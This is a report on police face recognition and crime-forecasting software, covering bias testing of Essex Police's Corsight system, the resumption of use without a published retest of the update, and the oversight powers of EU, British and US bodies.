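This example shows that the results can be reconciled, but it doesn't show that a constant advantage is the real explanation. Apollo 4 may also have differed from the version used in the vans.

Recognizing more of the listed people in one group helps the police find missing people as well as suspects, but it may be unfair. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passed the cameras in Essex was more likely to be identified if they were Black, and that this warranted further investigation. Black offenders would then face arrest more often than White offenders who passed the same cameras.

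Essex Police and the Cambridge researchers also describe the false alerts differently. Essex Police's public explanation, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although one in four participants were. The Cambridge researchers considered this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If errors were equally likely for everyone, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence of a difference, but Essex Police should not have said there was no evidence.

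### An update with no published retest

Essex Police stopped deploying the cameras on 26 August 2025. Ashby and colleagues attribute this to a run of three false alerts that month and the Cambridge results. The force asked its suppliers to address the difference the Cambridge team had found, and Corsight reported that it had changed the algorithm to reduce that difference. According to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*, the force believed the update had corrected the problem.

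Use resumed in April 2026. The public documents allow only a partial match between the tests and the software:

| Test or use | Software version | Conditions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Corsight_003 | Individual comparisons between photographs | July 2022 |
| Cambridge | Corsight software, version not stated by the police | Threshold 55, Essex vans, 188 actors | February 2025 |
| National Physical Laboratory | Apollo 4 | Threshold 55, 180,000 faces, video from 2022 | Testing dated May 2025, report published March 2026 |
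| Resumed use | Updated Corsight algorithm, version not stated | Threshold 55, about 2,000 faces | From April 2026 |

Ashby and colleagues date the laboratory's testing to 21 May 2025, three months before the pause. If that date is right, the laboratory tested a version of the software that preceded the update. A police spokesperson told Wilding and Booth that the force worked with the supplier to update the software and "then sought further academic assessment", which could give the impression that the laboratory tested the update.

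Neither the impact assessment nor the May 2026 explanation includes a version number for the updated algorithm or an independent test of it. On this evidence, Essex Police resumed using face recognition relying on the supplier's assurances and tests of older software.

The missing test matters because the supplier could have narrowed the gap in a way that made the system miss more of the Black people on the watchlist. Or it could have raised White people's scores, which might also increase their false alerts. The documents don't show what it did.

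The police also changed the settings. The system now ignores faces less than 60 pixels across in the live video, up from 50, and rejects watchlist photographs in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide. These changes should prevent some false alerts, but the first could also make the system miss people who are far from the camera. Even without the new algorithm, the police were no longer using the configuration that the Cambridge researchers tested.

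Other forces rely on the same tests. Kent Police (2026) list the 2022 NIST result and the Cambridge study in their own impact assessment.

### Four false alerts in 2.59 million faces

By February 2026, the Essex cameras had scanned 2,586,230 faces and produced 350 correct alerts and four recorded false ones. This is good evidence that false alerts are rare, but it can't show whether they are more common for one group than another.

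Suppose 5% of the people who passed the cameras belonged to group B. If everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, there would be an 81% chance that none of the four false alerts involved group B. If group B faced five times the risk, the chance would still be 39%, so finding none would do little to rule out a serious difference. If one of the four did involve group B, the best estimate would be that its members faced 6.3 times the risk of others, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.1 to 79 times.

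Even this calculation requires more information than the police have published, because it depends on the ethnicity of the people in the crowd as well as of those wrongly stopped. Essex Police do not routinely record the ethnic make-up of their watchlists either, although it can affect which passers-by trigger false alerts.

The four errors also had different causes:

| Date | Watchlist photograph | What happened |
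|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2024 | A small "thumbnail" copy | Low resolution led to a false alert |
| 18 August 2025 | A file of only 1.9 kilobytes | The system should have rejected it |
| 23 August 2025 | Reasonable quality | The score was 55.19, just above the threshold |
| 26 August 2025 | A missing child seen from the side | The score was 75.46 |

In the laboratory's test, no false alert scored above 61. The last alert in Essex scored far higher, so even a threshold of 63, at which the laboratory saw no errors, would not have prevented that alert. The laboratory's watchlist contained photographs taken from the front, so the test could not show how the software would handle a side view.

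Records from the street contain even less information about the people the system misses, since nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. After the first false alert, Essex Police replayed that day's video at a threshold of 40. The system then flagged nine people instead of five, and the extra four appeared to be correct matches. A replay like this can find some of the missed people, but not those who score below the lower threshold. Measuring the true-positive rate requires sending known people past the cameras, as both research teams did.

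The force's own review of past deployments found no differences between groups in interventions or arrests after an alert. This result can't disprove the Cambridge finding, which concerned who triggered alerts.

After use resumed, the cameras scanned another 353,000 faces over 22 deployments with no false matches, according to a company announcement quoted in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. This suggests that false alerts remained rare after the update, but it is not evidence that the update closed the gap in correct identifications.

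### What a test record must include

A test record should identify the exact software version, preferably with a hash of the installed files, because a reader cannot tell from names such as Corsight_003 and Apollo 4 whether two programs are the same. It should give the threshold and the size of the database or watchlist. It should also describe both sets of images being compared, including their resolution, the angle of the face and the age of the photographs. For live systems, it should also describe the cameras, lighting and crowd.

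The date must be the day the testers ran the software. The laboratory's report on Apollo 4 is dated March 2026, so a reader could easily assume it covers an update made in late 2025. The police should keep a matching record of the configuration in use and add an entry whenever they or the supplier change it. Anyone could then compare the two records to see which test results still apply.

By this standard, the Home Office's November 2026 statement that the algorithm in its live-recognition vans "has already been independently tested" is too vague to check, because it doesn't include a version, threshold or date.

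The laboratory could retest an update without another field trial by using its 2022 video for a paired audit of the old and new versions. It would still need new recordings for conditions missing from that video, such as dark evenings and watchlist photographs taken years earlier.

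## State oversight of police AI: powers, inspections and the dispute over feasibility

A test protects people from a faulty police system only if someone outside the police learns the result and can make the police act on it. British police chiefs learned in 2024 that the program that searches the Police National Database made more wrong matches for some groups than for others, and police were still using it two years later. The European Union, Britain and the United States give overseers different rights to see how such systems work and to stop their use.

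### The EU's AI Act: access for officials, little for the public

The AI Act bans some police uses of AI outright. Since February 2025, police may not use software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. They may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

The Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except to look for particular victims or missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find people suspected of certain serious crimes. These exceptions apply only in countries that have passed laws allowing them. A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency the police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. The judge or authority must decide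 whether the use is necessary and proportionate, which doesn't require knowing which software version the police run or how it performs on different groups.

The rules are looser when police search a database later with a still image. Police need approval within 48 hours, except when they are first trying to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to an offence, and that exemption would cover many ordinary searches.

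National supervising authorities are responsible for checking the software itself. For police systems, each country must appoint its data-protection authority or an equally independent body. The authority can demand the technical documentation and the data used for training and testing and, if these are not enough, the source code. A supplier of face recognition that fully follows the official European standards may assess its own product. Otherwise the product needs an outside assessment, which the supervising authority carries out for police systems. During that assessment, the authority can examine the trained model, including its weights, once other reasonable methods have failed. If a system breaks the rules, the authority can order the responsible company or police force to correct or withdraw it, normally within 15 working days.

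The public can't see the entries for police systems in the EU's register, because they go into a closed section that only the European Commission and the supervising authorities can open. Even these entries omit the description of the system's data and logic and any certificate from an outside assessor. When the police develop a system themselves, the technical file stays on their premises. The supervising authority must be able to see it immediately or obtain a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it. An authority whose engineers lack that clearance therefore couldn't use its right of access.

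These arrangements are largely untried, because the requirements for high-risk police systems do not apply until December 2027.

### Britain: a duty to check for bias

The duty to investigate bias in British law predates the current tests. Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully in three ways. Its policies gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Its data-protection assessment was flawed. It had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups, including people of different races and sexes.

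The force had never checked the software for bias, either itself or through an independent tester. An expert witness could not determine whether it was biased because the manufacturer kept the relevant details secret for commercial reasons. The court accepted that this secrecy might be understandable, but ruled that the police had a duty to check and could not pass it on to a supplier. It also rejected the argument that human review of every match was enough, since people also misidentify faces.

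The judges required the police to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, but did not find that it was. The ruling doesn't specify how large a test must be, what threshold it must use or when the police must repeat it. A force could therefore argue that a test of an earlier version satisfies the duty.

The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025), which sets out the case for a new law, cites the ruling as confirming that police face recognition has a legal basis in common law and a "patchwork" of legislation and guidance. The court accepted that the police had a general power to use it, but South Wales Police still lost the case. More recently, a court upheld the policy of London's Metropolitan Police. According to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the court concluded that the policy complied with human rights law and contained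 clear safeguards. A policy on where and when to use cameras can be lawful even if the software has not been tested.

Critics want Parliament to set the limits instead. In *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), Big Brother Watch objects that face recognition has spread through police forces and businesses without any specific legislation.

The ICO, the data-protection regulator, can already demand information, carry out compulsory audits, issue fines and order a force to stop using personal data unlawfully, according to its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026). It also expected to gain the power to commission technical reports and to compel witnesses to attend interviews. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the ICO used its existing powers against the Metropolitan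 Police in October 2026, issuing a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror, an outside platform.

### The proposed British watchdog

On 4 November 2026, the government announced an independent watchdog for police use of face recognition and similar technologies. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes that the watchdog take over and expand the work of existing overseers, monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office also promises to introduce a statutory code of practice and to require rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

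This would give the watchdog a slower way to stop a system than the ICO has, because the ICO can issue an enforcement notice without first going to court. The watchdog's advantage would have to come from expertise and from learning about problems sooner. The ICO points out that codes of practice are generally not directly enforceable, so regulators have to show a breach of the underlying legislation. A rule requiring a new test after every update would therefore be stronger if Parliament put it in the law itself rather than in the code.

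Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner William Webster, whose office the new body will probably absorb, welcomed the plan but listed many gaps. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster asks how national technical standards will emerge and whether the body will have enough money and specialist staff. Parliament had not yet received the bill when Webster wrote on 17 November.

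The Home Office has published only rough estimates of the cost:

| Item | Cost at 2025/26 prices |
|---|---|
| Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, now | £0.65 million a year |
| Forensic Science Regulator, now | £1.55 million a year |
| New watchdog, running costs | £2.2 million to £7.0 million a year |
| New watchdog, transition costs | £1.1 million to £3.4 million |
| Team of three to nine people to set it up | £0.2 million to £0.8 million |

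The lower estimate for running costs is the sum of the two existing budgets, so it includes no money for new duties. The upper estimate comes from the office that oversees surveillance powers such as phone tapping. The range works out at £51,000 to £163,000 a year for each of the 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales, and the watchdog would also have to cover forensic science and surveillance cameras. By comparison, the government recently spent £11 million to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition.

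The estimates suggest that a technical team is affordable. The Home Office puts the full cost of a fairly senior official at about £100,000 a year. At that rate, ten specialists would cost about £1 million a year, though people who can audit machine-learning systems may expect higher pay.

The watchdog's remit may also leave out some police AI. The Home Office considered covering biometrics, software that infers emotions or actions from people's bodies, and software that recognizes belongings. Crime-forecasting software was not on that list, although Parliament could add technologies later.

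### The United States: agencies that supervise themselves

Federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them for changes and train the staff who use them. They must also provide human oversight and a way to appeal. If a supplier withholds the model, the agency can test it by submitting inputs and examining the outputs.

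Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the systems. But an agency's own chief AI officer decides whether a system qualifies as high-impact and can waive requirements with a written justification. A police agency could also argue that a face match is only a lead, not a principal basis for any decision. The memorandum does not bind state and local police, who carry out most American policing.

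City inspectors general have produced some of the most detailed public audits of predictive systems. In March 2019, the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Commission reviewed PredPol, which forecasts where crimes will happen, and a points system for identifying "chronic offenders". Of the people on the offender list, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The inspector general could not determine whether PredPol had reduced crime, partly because police records of how long officers spent in the predicted areas were unreliable. Soon afterwards, the department ended the programme that included the offender list. It dropped PredPol in 2020, citing its budget.

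Chicago's police had used models to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. In January 2020, the city's inspector general reported that the scores were unreliable, that officers were poorly trained to use them, and that an arrest could raise a person's score even if it never led to a conviction. The department had stopped using the models two months earlier. The research organization RAND had found in a 2016 independent evaluation that the pilot scheme did not reduce violence, but the police replied that they had since changed the model. If so, the evaluation could not show whether the version then in use was effective.

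Both inspectors general found serious faults by comparing the lists and scores with police records and asking how officers used them. They did not need to examine the models' internals. But both reports came after police had used the tools for years, and in Los Angeles missing patrol records prevented the inspector general from answering the main question.

### What British inspectors examined

The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025), from the first audit in its series on police face recognition, gives both live and retrospective recognition the top rating, "high" assurance. The auditors made 17 recommendations, mostly about record-keeping, such as documenting how long the police keep data and which version of a policy is current.

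The auditors set out to examine, among other things, whether the technology's design met expectations of fairness and accuracy. To judge this, they read policies, interviewed staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations. The ICO (2025) says its audits focus on governance and the handling of personal data, and do not assess the technology in detail. It also calls the audit a snapshot in time.

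Watching a demonstration is a poor way to detect a group gap. Suppose the auditors had watched ten searches for unlisted Black people with a program that returns a wrong match in 5.5% of such searches, as the national database's program did in one laboratory setting. There would be a 57% chance that all ten went well. (The audit summary doesn't identify the search software, so this calculation is not a criticism of those two forces' own program.)

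The ICO published the summary in August 2025, 11 months after police chiefs had learned of the bias in the national database's program. In its December 2025 statement, the ICO said it was disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias "despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies" and asked for urgent clarification. The ICO had the power to demand test results, but it had little reason to do so if it didn't know a test existed.

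Essex Police had paused live facial recognition when the ICO audited the force in November 2025, Biometric Update reported. The auditors could examine how the force had governed the system, but not the configuration it began using in April 2026, which had an updated algorithm. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), published between those dates, advises all forces to test routinely for bias from the technology's design, its training data and the make-up of watchlists.

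By August 2026, the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO found that some areas met its standards but compliance was inconsistent overall. Forces needed clearer senior responsibility, better training and better records of where images came from and who received them. They also needed to check that their systems were accurate and to reduce the risk of bias. The ICO's deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* that a false match could lead to a wrongful accusation or arrest.

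In November 2026, the ICO made another 29 recommendations after auditing the Metropolitan Police. These totals can't be used to rank the forces, because the ICO tailors each audit's scope and advises against comparing its reports. The recommendations also address faults in procedures, so a force with excellent paperwork could receive very few recommendations even if its program were biased.

### What happens after a match

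His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, examined the use of retrospective searches. The Home Office requested the inspection when it published the laboratory's findings on the national database in December 2025. Its summary, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID*, expressed confidence that training and established procedures protected the public from the program's bias.

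The inspectors' report, published on 11 November 2026, gives reasons to doubt that. According to Bot Mutiny, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence, and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew this but checked too little. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Staff also searched with photographs that were blurred or showed several faces, and forces had kept custody images they should have deleted.

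Even a small proportion of cases could involve many people. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a face-recognition vendor's account of the report, gives a figure of 291,341 searches. If 56% of them returned a possible match, the rate before the police briefly raised the threshold, there were about 163,000 possible matches. Undue reliance on one in 1,000 of these would affect about 163 investigations.

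The inspectorate can publish such findings but can't order a chief constable to change anything. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported in 2025 that inspectors also wanted forces to make full use of retrospective facial recognition searches, which had reached about 250,000 in 2024. Inspectors can favour a tool and still criticize how officers use it, but they recommended expanding its use before they inspected the safeguards.

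The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that Police Scotland had no specific policy for retrospective image searches. The force relied on staff who knew the Home Office's technical guidance.

### Is an independent test of each version enough?

Supporters of independent testing have a strong case, because a laboratory can measure differences between groups without access to the model's weights or the supplier's trade secrets. It can also repeat the test on each new version. In the Bridges case, the manufacturer's secrecy prevented an expert from assessing bias, but the National Physical Laboratory later measured bias in other programs by submitting photographs and counting the results. The industry body techUK notes in *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* that recent tests of this kind found no statistically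 significant differences between groups at the settings police currently use.

The laboratory's testing of the national database identified the problem. The failure came afterwards, when police chiefs returned to the lower threshold. A more accurate test would not have changed that decision, but publishing the results or giving an outside body the power to block the lower threshold might have.

Essex Police's experience supports testing every version. The force already had two independent studies of its system when it resumed live facial recognition, but neither was a published test of the updated algorithm. The government's promise of independent testing will help little in such cases unless the law requires a new test before an update goes into use.

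Testing also has technical limits. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for unlisted people on the old database program, or about 650 for each of six groups if divided equally. Even if a group had no errors and all the searches were independent, its true error rate could be nearly 0.5%. Measuring rare errors requires larger tests, and suitable volunteers cost money to recruit. A laboratory also can't anticipate every photograph that officers will submit. The laboratory tested sharp photographs, so its error rates may not apply to the blurred and crowded images that inspectors found.

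These problems are manageable for face recognition, because testers can collect lower-quality images and recruit more volunteers. So testing each version is feasible, but it covers only the software's part in an arrest.

### Can human review contain the errors?

The police argue that people check every match before anyone acts on it. An operator and then an investigator check matches from a database search. In live recognition, an officer can compare the photograph with the person standing there and ask for identification. Thirteen forces were using live recognition in March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's research office. The Home Office reports that only 0.6% of live alerts in 2025 resulted in a false identification and 46% led to an arrest.

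Human checks are more convincing for live alerts than for database searches. An officer who stops the wrong person may discover the mistake within minutes, although the person has still had to endure the stop. An investigator who searches a database usually has only two photographs to compare, and the program selected one because it looked like the other.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports that people made mistakes in more than half of the trials with adult faces when they compared a photograph with a list of similar faces selected by a passport-checking system. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points, so selection and serious training can help.

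A second reviewer adds less protection if both reviewers rely on the same evidence. Suppose software returns 1,000 wrong matches and an operator rejects 80% of them, leaving 200. An investigator who independently rejects 80% of those leaves 40. If the investigator trusts the operator and rejects only 20%, 160 remain.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after a face search using blurred security footage returned his photograph. Before the arrest, they had shown a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The identification looked like independent evidence but was not, because the contractor had never seen the thief, only the same footage. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search or a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

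Human review can also leave the gap in wrong matches between groups proportionally unchanged. If reviewers reject 80% of wrong matches in every group, a group that had ten times as many as another before review will still have ten times as many afterward. To reduce the ratio, reviewers would have to catch a larger share of the wrong matches in the group that has more of them.

The EU AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it, but a country can exempt its police if it considers the rule disproportionate. Training is also easy to neglect. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that seven federal law-enforcement agencies had begun using face-recognition services without requiring training, and that staff ran about 60,000 searches while training was not required.

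Human review therefore reduces the harm from errors, particularly on the street, but the inspectorate's findings show that it cannot replace accurate software. Police don't have the software's weights, but they already have the information they need to measure the effect of human review. They could insert known wrong matches into operators' work and count how many the operators fail to catch.

### More access, better records and technical staff

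Legal and civil-liberties groups argue that oversight fails because overseers depend on what the police choose to tell them. JUSTICE, a law-reform charity, wants a body that can compel information, set testing requirements, issue compliance notices and publish its decisions. Liberty wants the body to have full and immediate access to information, and adequate staff and expertise. Its submission to the government's consultation proposes a system modelled on the AI Act and argues that the framework's success depends on this body. Liberty also wants independent approval for the most intrusive uses.

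The ICO's experience supports them. It says that data-protection law is not well placed to deal with technical standards in isolation. Its new power to commission technical reports could help, because a regulator can hire a laboratory for a particular investigation instead of employing every specialist itself. It would still need staff who know what to ask the laboratory and can tell whether the answer covers the version of the model in use.

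But "deeper access" can mean anything from a list of software versions to the model's weights. The known failures mostly call for the former:

| What went wrong | Main obstacle | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The ICO didn't learn of the database program's bias for more than a year | Disclosure | A duty to report such test results to the regulator |
| Police chiefs reversed the higher threshold | Will, and no outside approval | Power to review changes to important settings |
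| Essex Police resumed use without a published test of the update | No retesting rule | A required test of the exact new version |
| Investigators treated matches as evidence | Training and supervision | Regular inspection of case files |
| Los Angeles could not tell whether forecasts reduced crime | Records | Reliable patrol logs and areas for comparison |
| Police can't count the wanted people whom cameras miss | Technical | Trials in which known volunteers pass the cameras |
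| Forecasts and their audits use the same recorded crime | Technical | A measure of crime that doesn't depend on police records |

Nobody had to examine a model's internals to find the first five failures. Suppliers give up far less by disclosing version numbers, logs and test results than by disclosing weights, and they have weaker grounds for keeping such records secret. Access to the weights would be more useful for finding unusual images that cause false matches, or a backdoor that ordinary photographs never trigger. The AI Act reserves such access for cases in which other methods fail, which is reasonable for face matchers, provided the authority has someone who can use it.

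More power also risks duplication. The ICO opposes giving all oversight functions to one body, because the ICO would still be responsible for personal data and the two regulators could issue conflicting instructions. It suggests formal agreements between them and a legal duty to consult. Such an agreement should specify who receives test results, since a second regulator would not have helped in 2024 if the police had told neither regulator about the results.

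### Banning what nobody can adequately check

Some critics consider supervision the wrong goal. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls for a ban on face recognition and similar technologies, with only very specific exceptions. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) gives outsiders legal and ethical standards for judging police deployments. The three British deployments it assessed all failed to meet them.

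The case for a ban is strongest where a wrong result can do serious harm and no affordable test can reveal it. The police also have a stake in the result, and outsiders may not see the evidence for several years. On this view, the state must show that a system can be checked before using it on the public, rather than leave the public to prove harm afterwards.

Face recognition doesn't fit that argument well. Testers can photograph volunteers whose identities they know, count the system's errors, and repeat the test after an update. Many objections to live recognition concern privacy and the freedom to protest, which a perfectly accurate system would threaten at least as much. Those may be good reasons for a ban, but they don't depend on whether anyone can verify the software.

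Supporters of regulated use also point to benefits that a ban would lose. Gikay (2026) argues that live and retrospective recognition have proved effective at finding suspects and people wanted by the courts. The Home Office reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that overall crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the previous year. The arrests are direct evidence that the cameras found people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence because a comparison with the previous year can't separate the cameras' effect from other changes.

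Crime prediction fits the argument better. Predictions of who will offend can mark people as dangerous because police have paid attention to them before, and the rearrest data used to check those predictions may reflect the same attention. Chicago's inspector general found unreliable scores and a risk that arrests without convictions would count against people. But the AI Act's ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality, so adding one relevant fact about a crime might take a system outside the ban.

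That ban doesn't cover forecasts about places, and the Act's list of high-risk police uses doesn't name them either. Yet patrols guided by such forecasts can generate the records that justify more patrols. A workable rule could depend on the offence. Police could forecast car theft, which most owners report, and check the forecasts against insurance claims. They have no comparable record for drug possession, so a legislature that wanted only checkable systems would have good reason to forbid forecasts of it.
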